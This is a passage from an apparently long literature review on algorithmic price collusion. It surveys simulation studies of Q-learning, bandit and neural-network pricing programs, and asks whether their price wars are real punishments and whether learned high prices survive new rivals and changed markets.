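| Two firms, demand that varies at random (larger of two variations) | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | less than 60% |

The gain fell with three firms partly because learning became harder, as each program's table grew from 3,375 entries to around 50,000. When the programs explored more and learned more gradually, the gain rose to nearly 75 per cent.

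The researchers counted a run as settled when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Runs took from about 400,000 to several million periods to settle. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote the original program in another language and got the same gains of 70 to 90 per cent. The replication makes a coding error unlikely, but it doesn't test whether the market is realistic.

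Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) point out in *Artificial Collusion* that a high profit gain doesn't show how firms sustain their prices. Two programs that each charged the monopoly price whatever the other did would have a profit gain of 100 per cent.

### Learned retaliation

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by responding to each other's price cuts. Den Boer and colleagues show how this works in a version of the market with only two prices, a low competitive price and a high monopoly price.

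| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.3375 |
| Low | High | 0.3679 |
| High | Low | 0.1180 |
| Low | Low | 0.2229 |

Suppose both programs charge the high price if their prices matched in the last period, and the low price if they didn't. A firm that undercuts once earns 0.3679. Both firms then charge the low price for one period, earning 0.2229 each, and return to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.95, those two periods are worth 0.580 to the firm that undercut, compared with 0.658 if it had stayed at the high price. A Q-learning program can learn by trial and error that undercutting is less profitable, because the low profit that follows an undercut reduces its estimate of the value of undercutting.

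Den Boer and colleagues ran this version 1,000 times. Both programs ended up with the matching rule in 41 per cent of runs. In another 2.4 per cent, both used a harsher rule that never returns to the high price after a cut, and in 3.6 per cent both always charged the low price. In the remaining 53 per cent, the two rules were not best responses to each other. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so much of the high pricing did not depend on retaliation that made undercutting unprofitable for both.

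Calvano and colleagues let each program choose among fifteen prices. In about half of runs, each program's pricing rule was a best response to the other's. In the other half, programs usually earned only slightly less than a best response would have. Forcing one program to cut its price typically led the other to cut too, although researchers disagree about whether this is punishment.

Retaliation works only on programs that give weight to later profit, so less patient programs should charge less. They mostly did: as the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from 85 to 16 per cent. A gain of 16 per cent is close to competition, because the exact competitive price is not on the list and charging the next price up gives a gain of 12 per cent. But at still lower discount factors the gain rose slightly, which the weight on later profit can't explain. Calvano and colleagues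 suspect that a lower discount factor also gives new results more weight relative to old ones, which can make learning less reliable.

### Never finding out that undercutting pays

A program can also keep its price high because it hasn't tried lower ones. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen with Q-learning. Suppose every entry in both programs' tables starts at zero, and both programs happen to charge the same high price throughout exploration. The entry for repeating that price becomes positive, while the entries for undercutting it stay at zero. When exploration ends, each program chooses the price with the highest entry, so both keep charging the high price indefinitely.

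The same accident could lock in the competitive price. Chica and colleagues calculate a minimum probability of lock-in from this one sequence of events. That minimum is above zero but may be tiny, so their proof shows that lock-in is possible without showing that it is common. With fifteen prices and two firms, for example, the chance that both pick a given price in the first period alone is 1 in 225.

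This was probably not the main cause of high prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. If it were, more exploration should have lowered prices, but the profit gain tended to be largest when programs explored extensively and changed their estimates slowly. Going too far with either reduced the gain.

Prices also depend on how much a program learns from each trial. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, discusses work by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes on programs that also use economic theory to estimate what every other price would have earned. After a period in which both firms charged 1.925, such a program could calculate that charging 1.66 would have earned it 0.412, even if it had never tried that price. In this work, the extra estimates made learning much faster, and prices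 typically fell to the competitive level.

### Trials that coincide

Bandits keep no record of rivals' prices, so they can't retaliate against a price cut. They can still arrive at high prices if they often try the same price at the same time. In the two-price market, suppose each program tries both prices equally often and independently of the other. The low price earns an average of 0.295 and the high price 0.228, so both programs learn to charge the low price. If the two programs always happen to try the same price in the same period, the low price earns 0.2229 and the high price 0.3375, so both learn to charge the high price. The high price earns more on average whenever the rival's price matches in more than about 69 per cent of trials.

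Two copies of one program might well try prices in the same order if they start at the same time in identical shops and chance has little effect on sales. The economists Hansen, Misra and Pai attribute high prices among bandit algorithms to correlated price experiments.

Banchio and Mantegazza describe a related process called spontaneous coupling. According to Chica and colleagues' summary, programs that rarely explore make lasting errors in their estimates of what each price earns, and these errors become correlated between the two programs. For example, when both charge the low price, both earn little and lower their estimates for it. Each may still have an estimate for the high price from when both charged it. Once that estimate is the higher of the two, both programs raise their prices at about the same time. Prices can keep cycling back up without settling.

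Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning programs without memory and found profit gains only slightly above the 12 per cent that the price list can produce by itself, so coinciding trials alone don't seem to explain the much larger gains of programs with memory. The comparison is less useful for ruling out incomplete learning, because a program without memory has only 15 entries to learn instead of 3,375 and can explore each one far more thoroughly.

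### Demand curves that leave out rivals

Simultaneous price changes can also mislead a program that fits a demand curve. In Wu and Zeevi's two-seller market, a seller's sales equal 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price. If the two prices vary independently, a seller that ignores its rival correctly estimates that raising its price by 1 reduces its sales by 1 unit.

Suppose the two prices always rise and fall together. When the seller raises its price by 1, the rival's price also rises by 1, which brings back 0.4 units. The seller therefore estimates a loss of only 0.6 units, underestimating how sensitive its customers are to its own price. On its fitted curve, revenue is highest at a price of 2.5 ÷ (2 × 0.6), or 2.08, which is the monopoly price.

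Wu and Zeevi prove that when sellers ignore each other and gradually stop experimenting, their average prices settle at levels that depend on chance. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, most runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered near the competitive price. These high prices are fragile, since independent firms have no particular reason to choose the same schedule.

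The seller that experiments more also gets better estimates, because most of its price changes are unrelated to its rival's. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the other. If both keep experimenting strongly, prices become competitive, but the experiments cost money. A seller that randomly raises or lowers its price by 0.2 each period gives up 0.04 each time, compared with competitive revenue of 2.44 per period.

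Sellers that include rivals' prices in their demand curves can avoid this cost. They learn the true curve while experimenting less over time, and on average they earn the full competitive revenue. In a mixed market, they earn more than sellers that ignore rivals. Wu and Zeevi conclude that a seller does better by modelling its rivals, whatever the others do, and that prices are competitive when every seller does so.

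If firms can easily get rivals' prices, ignoring those prices is therefore unlikely to keep prices high for long. But Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers make a forecast from rivals' past prices and choose the best price for the coming period only. They could not learn to retaliate, so their competitive prices do not contradict Calvano and colleagues' results.

### Learning speed

In the middle of Calvano and colleagues' range of settings, programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change an hour, that is 97 years. Shorter periods reduce this time only up to a point, because a program can't measure what a new price earns until customers have had time to react.

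Den Boer and colleagues explain that retaliation takes so long to learn because a rival's next price hardly depends on what the program just did while the rival still chooses mostly at random. In their two-price market, the matching rule becomes a best response to itself only once random choices fall below 29 per cent, which took 12,308 periods. Both programs must then start to prefer the high price at about the same time. If only one does, it earns 0.1180 and its estimate for the high price falls again. When random choices faded ten times faster, the share of runs that ended in retaliation fell from 46 to 16 per cent.

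Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market but allowed any price within a range. One neural network estimates what each price will earn in the long run, and another chooses prices using those estimates. Each result also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the program needs fewer trials. After about 50,000 periods, the average profit gain across 100 runs was about 30 per cent. That many periods would take almost six years with hourly prices, or just under a year with a new price every ten minutes.

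A gain of 30 per cent is not very impressive in this market. Frick puts the gain from choosing prices at random at 40 per cent, since most permitted prices are above the competitive one. In 36 per cent of Frick's tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. But that share was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so the share is a poor guide to how much retaliation the programs had learned.

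Results for other neural-network methods conflict. In Frick's tests, a method called proximal policy optimization reached a profit gain of more than 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the same method generally settled closer to the competitive price than Q-learning with a table did. High prices also tended to be less likely when two different neural-network methods competed. The set-up seems to matter at least as much as how advanced the method is.

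### Would firms use such programs?

Even successful learning may come too late to benefit the firm. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, earnings after period 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total value a firm is supposed to maximize. During those first 165 periods, the programs choose prices almost entirely at random. They still earn an average of 0.280 per period, more than the competitive 0.223, but only because most of the prices on their list are above the competitive price. Random choices from a list centred on the competitive price would earn 0.172.

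The discount factor is unrealistic for fast-changing prices. If a period lasts an hour, a value of 0.95 makes a euro earned this time tomorrow worth 29 cents today. A firm could set the discount factor closer to 1, but Q-learning then works badly. In the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in retaliation fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1. Frick's programs avoid this problem by maximizing average profit without discounting.

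A firm might also earn more with different software. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a bandit algorithm whose performance guarantee holds whatever its rival does. They used a discount factor of 0.9999 and counted discounted profits from the start, including early exploration. When both firms used Q-learning, each had a profit gain of 49 per cent. When one switched to Exp3, its gain rose to 62 per cent and the other's fell to 26 per cent.

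The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning algorithms can learn to collude only on timescales that don't matter to firms. It also objects that the simulated firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and price lists, and start at the same moment, which suggests that real firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronize so closely. The paper argues that competition authorities don't yet have reason to be especially suspicious of pricing software unless firms use it to carry out a cartel agreement or design it to collude.

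The faster learning in Frick's simulations weakens the objection about time but not the one about synchronization, because both firms there also use the same method from the start. Sellers who buy the same repricing software might use the same method without any agreement, but they would rarely start it at the same time. Training in a simulated market could save time, but it can't teach a program what real customers will pay, and what the program learns with one rival may not work with another.

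Slow learning makes it less likely that Q-learning has raised prices in real shops. It matters less to the question of whether a trained program gives up profit now to earn more later. Synchronization is relevant to both questions, because identical programs that start together are also the most likely to reach high prices without any foresight, just because their trials happen to coincide.

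## Whether price wars after a price cut are punishments

When researchers forced one of Calvano and colleagues' trained programs to cut its price, the other usually cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. Calvano and colleagues took this price war as evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. If so, each program keeps its price high because of how its rival would later respond to a cut, which would be a clear case of forward-looking choice. But a program can also respond to a price cut in ways that don't deter undercutting.

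### What a punishment has to do

In the theory of repeated games, firms follow a path, such as charging the monopoly price in every period. A punishment is a response that makes it unprofitable for a firm to leave the path. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trace the simplest kind of punishment to the economist James Friedman. Each firm charges the high price until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. The economist Dilip Abreu later generalized this to punishments of other lengths and strengths.

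Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, restate Abreu's condition that the gain from deviating must never exceed the loss from the punishment that follows. This has to hold during a punishment as well as before it, because a price war also costs the firm that wages it, and the threat is empty if that firm would rather not carry it out.

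In the simulated market, a firm that undercuts the monopoly price can raise its profit from 0.338 to 0.412, a gain of 0.074. If its rival then charges the competitive price forever, the firm can do no better than charge it too and earn 0.223, which is 0.115 less than before in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, undercutting is unprofitable if

0.115 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) > 0.074

This holds when δ is above roughly 0.39. At the value of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, the later losses are worth about 2.19 today, or 30 times the gain. Even a single period at the competitive price would cost 0.109, which is enough to deter the cut. A short price war can therefore be an effective punishment when firms are this patient.

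### The case for learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of programs that had finished learning and forced one program in each pair to charge, for a single period, the price that would earn it the most profit in that period. Both programs then followed their own policies. Prices fell and in most cases returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the price cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it.

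The size of the forced cut made little difference to the response. When both programs had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program lowered its price by about 13 per cent in the next period. After a small cut, prices therefore fell further than the cut itself. If one program went from 1.78 to 1.74, both charged roughly 1.55 in the next period. Calvano and colleagues argue that this overshooting makes sense as a punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

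They also found that learning settings with harsher price wars tended to have higher profits (correlation 0.76). Punishment can't deter programs that have no memory or give no weight to future profits, so their low profit gains also fit this account.

A rival might also follow a price cut in order to compete. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculated that a firm interested only in current profit would follow a rival's price cut by 29 to 44 per cent of its size. They then copied a running market, forced a price cut in one copy and compared the two. Q-learning programs responded with cuts 1.3 times as large as the forced one, which is too large to be ordinary competition, and the forced cut lost money.

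Tran and Yu call a response enforcement if it exceeds this competitive benchmark and makes the cut unprofitable, whatever rule produces it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use a stricter definition, under which the response must protect a particular path and make even the best available deviation unprofitable. Some of the disagreement about these price wars arises because people use different definitions.

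Not every simulation produces a price war. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2025 paper on a related pricing market, found a visible response to a price cut in only two of 50 experiments. In the rest, the other program's price hardly moved.

### Price wars that deter nobody

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price increases also set off price wars. This is odd if the price wars are punishments, because a firm that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, which has no reason to discourage that. They also found that programs could settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalize departures from them.

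Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that such behaviour can still be collusion. Friedman's strategy, for instance, punishes any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. But they found it puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error. The finding doesn't rule out punishment, but it would be less surprising if the programs cut their prices whenever they see an unfamiliar combination of prices.

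Den Boer and colleagues constructed an example in which a price war looks like punishment although the two policies are not best responses to each other. It uses the market with only two prices, and each firm's next price depends on the last pair:

| Own last price | Rival's last price | Firm A charges | Firm B charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| High | Low | High | Low |
| Low | High | Low | High |
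| Low | Low | High | High |

Suppose both firms charge the high price and someone forces A to charge the low one for one period. In the next period, both firms charge the low price, and then they return to the high one. A gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 a period later, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27.

This looks just like the pattern in the larger market, but A never responds when B undercuts. B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338, so no threat of punishment keeps B's price high. B just follows a less profitable policy. In this small example, forcing B to cut its price would reveal the problem immediately. With fifteen prices, a profitable plan may take several steps, and testing a single cut may not be enough to find it.

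### An audit of 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso searched for such plans in the fifteen-price market. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million periods each, then froze the policies. They easily reproduced the price war itself. After they forced one program to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, after an average of 4.7 periods. This answers one of den Boer and colleagues' objections, that the averages in the original study might hide very different behaviour in individual runs.

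Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other program then cut its price, typically from about 1.78 to 1.51, and prices recovered as before. This confirms Epivent and Lambin's observation in a large sample.

Prices recovered after the cut because most pairs of programs would have returned to the same pattern of prices after any disturbance. Once both policies are frozen, the last pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible pairs of prices, so the researchers could trace where each one leads. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, or 89 per cent, every starting point led to the same prices or the same repeating cycle. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92 per cent of their runs, but they took it to mean that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

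As a control, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced cut with 1,024 pairs of programs whose tables contained random numbers. Prices still returned to their starting point 70 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for trained programs. Prices recovered much faster with trained programs (in 5 periods instead of 14) and more often returned to a high level. This comparison doesn't explain why trained programs cut their prices so consistently before the recovery.

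The programs' responses to price cuts may partly be left over from early learning. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival that chooses at random is about 1.58, and Calvano and colleagues' programs start with tables that favour this price in every situation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that as exploration fades, the programs rarely revisit most price combinations, so the table entries for those combinations change little. A program that meets an unfamiliar combination might then fall back on a price near 1.58. This would explain why price cuts of any size, and even price increases, produce similar responses, and why prices overshoot after small cuts. Nobody has tested this explanation. It is probably incomplete, because the actual responses were somewhat lower, averaging between about 1.47 and 1.55.

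In another test, the trained programs faced a scripted rival that followed Friedman's strategy. The rival started at a high price and would have stayed there, but 77 per cent of the programs undercut it within four periods. The rival then switched to the competitive price for good, and the programs never went back to cooperating.

A frozen program, however, cannot learn that its new rival is unforgiving. Each pair of programs had also settled on its own prices, so the starting prices in this test were often unfamiliar, and these programs tend to cut when prices are unfamiliar. The result is good evidence that the programs had not learned how punishment works in general, but weaker evidence about whether they had learned to avoid retaliation from the partner they trained with, especially since most of the price premium also disappeared when the researchers paired frozen programs from different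 runs.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested whether a table this small can hold a proper punishment by writing two policies by hand in the same format. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold. When a scripted rival undercut it for five periods, it charged the competitive price for five periods and then raised its price again. The other policy uses its own last price to keep the punishment going, so once it has charged the competitive price, it does so forever. Both worked as intended, so the size of the table doesn't explain why the learned responses are so irregular.

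Programs can learn tidier rules in simpler markets. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning programs in its market learned "win-stay lose-shift", the matching rule that programs often learned in den Boer and colleagues' two-price market.

### One cut loses money, but a longer plan pays

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the simple cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of their pairs, which agrees with Calvano and colleagues. On average, the program gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in discounted profit afterwards.

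They then calculated the best plan against each frozen partner using dynamic programming, which finds the most valuable action in every situation, taking later consequences into account. The best plan earned 17.5 per cent more on average than the program's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already doing as well as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such programs.

A longer plan can be profitable even when a single cut is unprofitable, because after a forced cut the program goes back to its own policy, which may handle the price war badly. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can keep prices high through "self-punishment", without taking account of rivals' prices. The losses that follow a cut can then come from the program's own later choices. A better plan would avoid those choices, or would keep undercutting a partner that doesn't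 respond, as firm B could in the two-price example. Sivachandran and Paleja note that testing single deviations is enough to establish an equilibrium only if none is profitable in any situation, including the middle of a price war.

These results seem to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that in about half of runs, each program's policy was a best response to the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier study checked only one-step improvements, and only at the prices the programs actually charged. The earlier study's description of its method supports this reading. Calvano and colleagues say they solved a system of linear equations, but finding the best plan means choosing a maximum in every situation, which is not a linear problem.

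Differences in training also explain some of the gap. Training in the audit stopped after two million periods, while Calvano and colleagues trained until the policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 per cent on average, and a single cut was still unprofitable in all five. Five pairs is a very small sample, and the average doesn't show whether some were close to equilibrium.

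Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices last because the programs never try the deviations that would be profitable. This is convincing for plans with several steps but less so for single price cuts, because a program explores by trying a random price and then, once exploration has become rare, usually returning to its policy. Researchers later force more or less the same deviation on it. The programs therefore had chances to learn that a single cut would lose them money, even if they never discovered a better plan with several steps.

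### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if programs keep prices high because they anticipate retaliation, and spurious if the programs are only missing a chance to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring in a market where firms sell identical products that cost them 1 per unit and customers will pay up to 2.

With random exploration, programs without memory learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory also priced competitively when they gave little weight to future profit, but when they gave it a lot of weight, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit. The programs in this last group had a price war after a forced price cut.

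The other method, optimistic initialization, fills the table with unrealistically high values at the start. Each price a program tries then earns less than the table's estimate, so the program tries another. These programs reached high prices even when they had no memory or gave almost no weight to later profit. In those cases, no punishment followed a forced price cut.

So a price war helps to distinguish programs that could benefit from retaliation from those that could not, but the audit suggests that the two categories overlap. The programs in the audit respond to a single price cut in ways that make it unprofitable, which fits genuine collusion, but they also miss more profitable plans, which fits spurious collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this incomplete deterrence.

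Sivachandran and Paleja interfered with retaliation in two ways while pricing programs were learning. They reduced a program's reward if its prices depended on whether its rival had recently undercut it, and they added invented experiences in which the program undercut its rival and met no retaliation. Without either change, the programs' profit gain was 88 per cent. The penalty alone reduced it somewhat, the invented experiences alone made little difference, and both together reduced it to less than 1 per cent.

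The invented experiences alone did not bring prices down, as they should have if the programs had kept prices high only because they hadn't discovered that undercutting pays. Prices stayed high as long as real retaliation was possible, perhaps because the programs kept finding that undercutting had a cost. This interpretation is tentative, since the result may depend on how many invented experiences a program gets, and the penalty could disrupt learning in other ways. But the experiment is some of the better evidence that retaliation matters, because it changes the supposed cause instead of inferring it from a price war.

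### Programs that use neural networks

A forced price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of Frick's tests. In those tests, the other neural-network program typically punished the cut for one period, and prices then rose gradually. When Frick repeated the same cut for five periods, 83 per cent of the previously unprofitable cuts were still unprofitable.

The other 64 per cent of cuts were profitable, but typically by only a few hundredths of a per cent. Such a small gain is hard to learn about, so these programs may have had little reason to change their prices even without effective punishment. In about a fifth of the simulations with profitable cuts, a price war followed but was too weak to deter the cuts.

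In one run that Frick examined closely, prices could settle at two levels. They returned to the higher level after a small deviation, but a large deviation sent them to the lower one, near the competitive price. In most of the audited Q-learning pairs, by contrast, prices ended in the same place whatever the disturbance. Frick tested particular cuts and did not search for the best plan against each frozen rival, so longer plans might be profitable here too.

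### Contingent response and forward-looking choice

A price war alone does not pass the test of contingent response, which requires behaviour to adapt when its consequences change. A frozen program that cuts its price after its rival does is only looking up a different entry in its table. The same kind of lookup starts an unnecessary price war after a rival raises its price.

The better evidence that pricing programs adjust to their circumstances comes from changing the conditions under which they learn. Programs learned to charge less when researchers removed their memory, or penalized retaliation and added experiences of unpunished undercutting. These results show that the learning process adapts to the consequences of undercutting, but not that a finished policy would.

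The case that the programs take the future into account is stronger, though it applies mainly to single cuts. A typical program in the audit gives up 0.035 now by keeping its price high, and avoids losing 0.208 later. Its table adds immediate and later profit together, it had opportunities to learn about both, and programs that give later profit less weight mostly charge less. It plans poorly, since it forgoes 17.5 per cent, but a system can take the future into account without finding the best plan.

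The more direct test would hold the rival's price fixed while the program goes on learning. It would need a comparison group whose rivals still retaliate, because a program that had settled on a high price for some reason other than the threat of retaliation might also start to undercut once it had explored enough.

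## Whether learned collusion survives new rivals and changed markets

The programs in these experiments learned against one rival in one unchanging market. A shop might train such a program in a simulation and then install it in a real market with a different rival. The program might keep prices high from the start, without learning anything further. If it doesn't, it might get back to high prices by continuing to learn from its profits. If that fails too, a new program trained from scratch in the real market might still end up pricing high, because the learning method tends to produce high prices.

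A frozen policy would pass the transfer test if it kept prices high with the new rival. A program that recovers only by learning further shows contingent response instead of transfer. If a new program succeeds, that is evidence about the learning method, not about any policy the method has produced.

### Frozen policies with new partners

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs in a twenty-price version of Calvano and colleagues' market, then froze their policies and paired programs from different runs. The programs had average profit gains of 70 to 87 per cent with their training partners, depending on costs. With new partners, their average profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there however long they played.

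Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a larger test with 2,000 new pairings in the fifteen-price market. The price-based collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which means the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. In 7.4 per cent of pairings, prices were below the competitive level. The index fell about as far, to 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so the drop can't be explained by programs having learned to charge different amounts.

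In the market with only two prices, two successful policies can fail when paired. The matching rule charges the high price if both prices matched in the last period and the low price if they didn't. Two firms that use it return to the high price from any starting point, as do firms A and B in den Boer and colleagues' example, where A charges the low price only when it has just undercut its rival. But if A faces a firm that uses the matching rule, and A starts at the high price and the other firm at the low one, neither price ever changes. The other firm stays low because the prices don't match, and A stays high because it hasn't undercut its rival. A then earns 0.118 per period, about half the competitive profit of 0.223. From the other three starting points, both firms reach the high price.

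With fifteen prices there are 225 starting points, and policies can be mismatched in many more ways. Eschenbaum and colleagues traced two pairs of programs that had settled on the same high price. After the pairs swapped partners, prices could end up in several places, but never at the original price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's programs also adapted poorly to simple rivals. Against a rival that always charged the competitive price, they charged about 1.53 on average, when the most profitable reply in a single period would have been 1.47. Against one that always charged the monopoly price, they charged about 1.57 on average, when the most profitable single-period reply would have been 1.66.

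A change in the rival's costs also disrupted frozen policies. Eschenbaum and colleagues raised cost and quality together, so the profits available stayed the same and only the prices shifted. When a program met a rival whose costs differed from those of its training partner, the collusion index fell by 72 per cent on average. Most of the remaining gain from collusion went to the firm with lower costs.

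High prices survived a change of partner much better when each program could see only its own last price. For some cost levels, the programs learned to price high and did equally well with partners they hadn't trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this robust collusion, but a program that can't see its rival's price can't respond to a price cut. The programs carried over a pricing pattern that doesn't depend on the rival, and their new partners had all learned under the same restriction. A rival that undercut these programs might have done very well.

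### Programs that keep learning

Calvano and colleagues let their rematched programs keep learning without random exploration. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, not far above the 12 per cent that the price list alone can produce. It then rose, and the programs settled in less than a tenth of the time they originally needed. The final profit gain was somewhat lower than before, but turning exploration back on restored the original level. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that continued learning restored high profits, with average gains of roughly 65 to 88 per cent across different combinations of costs.

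The programs may have recovered quickly because they had kept some useful knowledge, but there are other explanations. The original learning was slow partly because the exploration schedule made programs choose at random for hundreds of thousands of periods. Without that schedule, even an untrained program might settle sooner.

The old table may also have helped simply because its values were too high. They reflect the high profits earned with the previous partner, so they work much like optimistic initialization, which can produce high prices even among programs without memory. In their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues gave untrained programs large, equal starting values and no random exploration, and these programs learned to collude almost perfectly. Comparing such untrained programs with rematched programs whose tables have equally high values would show how much the earlier training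 contributed.

### Training new programs in a changed market

Calvano and colleagues trained new programs for each changed market in their other robustness checks, so those checks test the learning method. Collusion weakened most when an extra firm entered and left at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 periods at a time. The profit gain then fell below 60 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent of runs produced policies that were best responses to each other at the prices actually charged, and a price cut was often profitable.

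Unequal costs mattered less. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.25, the profit gain was still 71 per cent, and the less efficient firm received a disproportionate share of it. Small demand shocks that the programs couldn't observe reduced the gain only to 80 per cent. Random changes in costs can be more disruptive. *Collusion and artificial intelligence*, a thesis on sellers that take turns setting prices, reports that programs could settle on a steady price or a regular cycle when uncertainty was modest. With greater uncertainty, only price wars occurred, though profits stayed above the competitive level.

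When programs can observe demand before setting a price, theory predicts that impatient firms may have to charge less when demand is high, because the temptation to undercut is greater then. Ye (2025) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* with two sellers of an identical product, whose monopoly price was 3 when demand was low and 5 when it was high. The table gives prices for the most common pattern at each discount factor, and profits as a share of what perfect collusion would earn.

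| Discount factor | Price, low demand | Price, high demand | Profit share | Profit share with fixed demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2.14 | 3.13 | 72% | 85% |
| 0.66 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 33% | 27% |

The less patient programs charged less when demand was high, and this pattern disappeared when Ye removed their memory of past prices. This is decent evidence that later profit affects what such programs learn. But the results match theory only loosely. In theory, the best collusive price should be lower at high demand only when the discount factor is below about 0.58, while most of Ye's programs still charged less at high demand with a factor of 0.66.

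Results for finer price lists conflict. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, the profit gain was still 70 per cent with 100 possible prices, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. Part of the gap arises because the index uses prices instead of profits. If both firms charge the same price, an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37 per cent. Training length may explain some of the rest, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods whatever the size of the table. Klein (2021) found in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* that when sellers take turns, longer price lists increasingly led to price cycles instead of a steady price, with prices still above the competitive level.

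The learning method also seems to need a steady partner to produce collusion. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) trained groups of four Q-learning programs for 8,000 rounds. Some programs kept the same partner throughout, while others got a random new one about every 50 rounds. Keeping the same partner raised the average profit gain over training by 27 percentage points (95 per cent interval 20 to 35).

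Retaliation can't explain all of this, because the difference lasted until the end of training when programs could not see each other's prices. When they could, it was no longer detectable by the end. Arslan and colleagues suspect spontaneous coupling, in which the estimates of two programs that always meet rise together, but their tests of this explanation had mixed results.

### Unlike algorithms and firms that choose between them

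In Den Boer and colleagues' study, a firm did better by switching from Q-learning to a bandit algorithm, and Deng and colleagues found high prices less likely when different neural-network methods competed. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) report in *Beyond Human Intervention* that even unequal learning settings make it rare for all the programs to earn high profits, although programs that model their rivals can overcome this.

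Some differences have the opposite effect. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, gave two Q-learning programs different lengths of memory and found that they settled on fixed prices more often, with fewer price cycles. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) likewise concludes that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion. So using different software doesn't necessarily make two firms less likely to collude.

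People can also decline to use the software. In a laboratory market described in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that had already learned to collude with copies of itself. Fewer did so over time, and this reversed the collusion.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether firms would choose software that leads to high prices. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies and grouped them by how well they colluded with their training partners and how easily a rival could exploit them. Each firm chose a type of policy and how fast it would keep learning. The policy then faced a rival it had not trained with for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They looked for equilibria, in which neither firm would gain by choosing differently.

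When both firms had costs of 1, these choices could lead to high prices. In one equilibrium, both firms picked policies that were good at colluding but easy to exploit, and had them learn quickly. Their profit gain reached about 70 per cent. In another equilibrium, where firms chose at random among several options, the profit gain was about 50 per cent. Collusion was weaker when the policies started with more pessimistic profit estimates, which fits the idea that leftover optimistic estimates help rematched programs recover.

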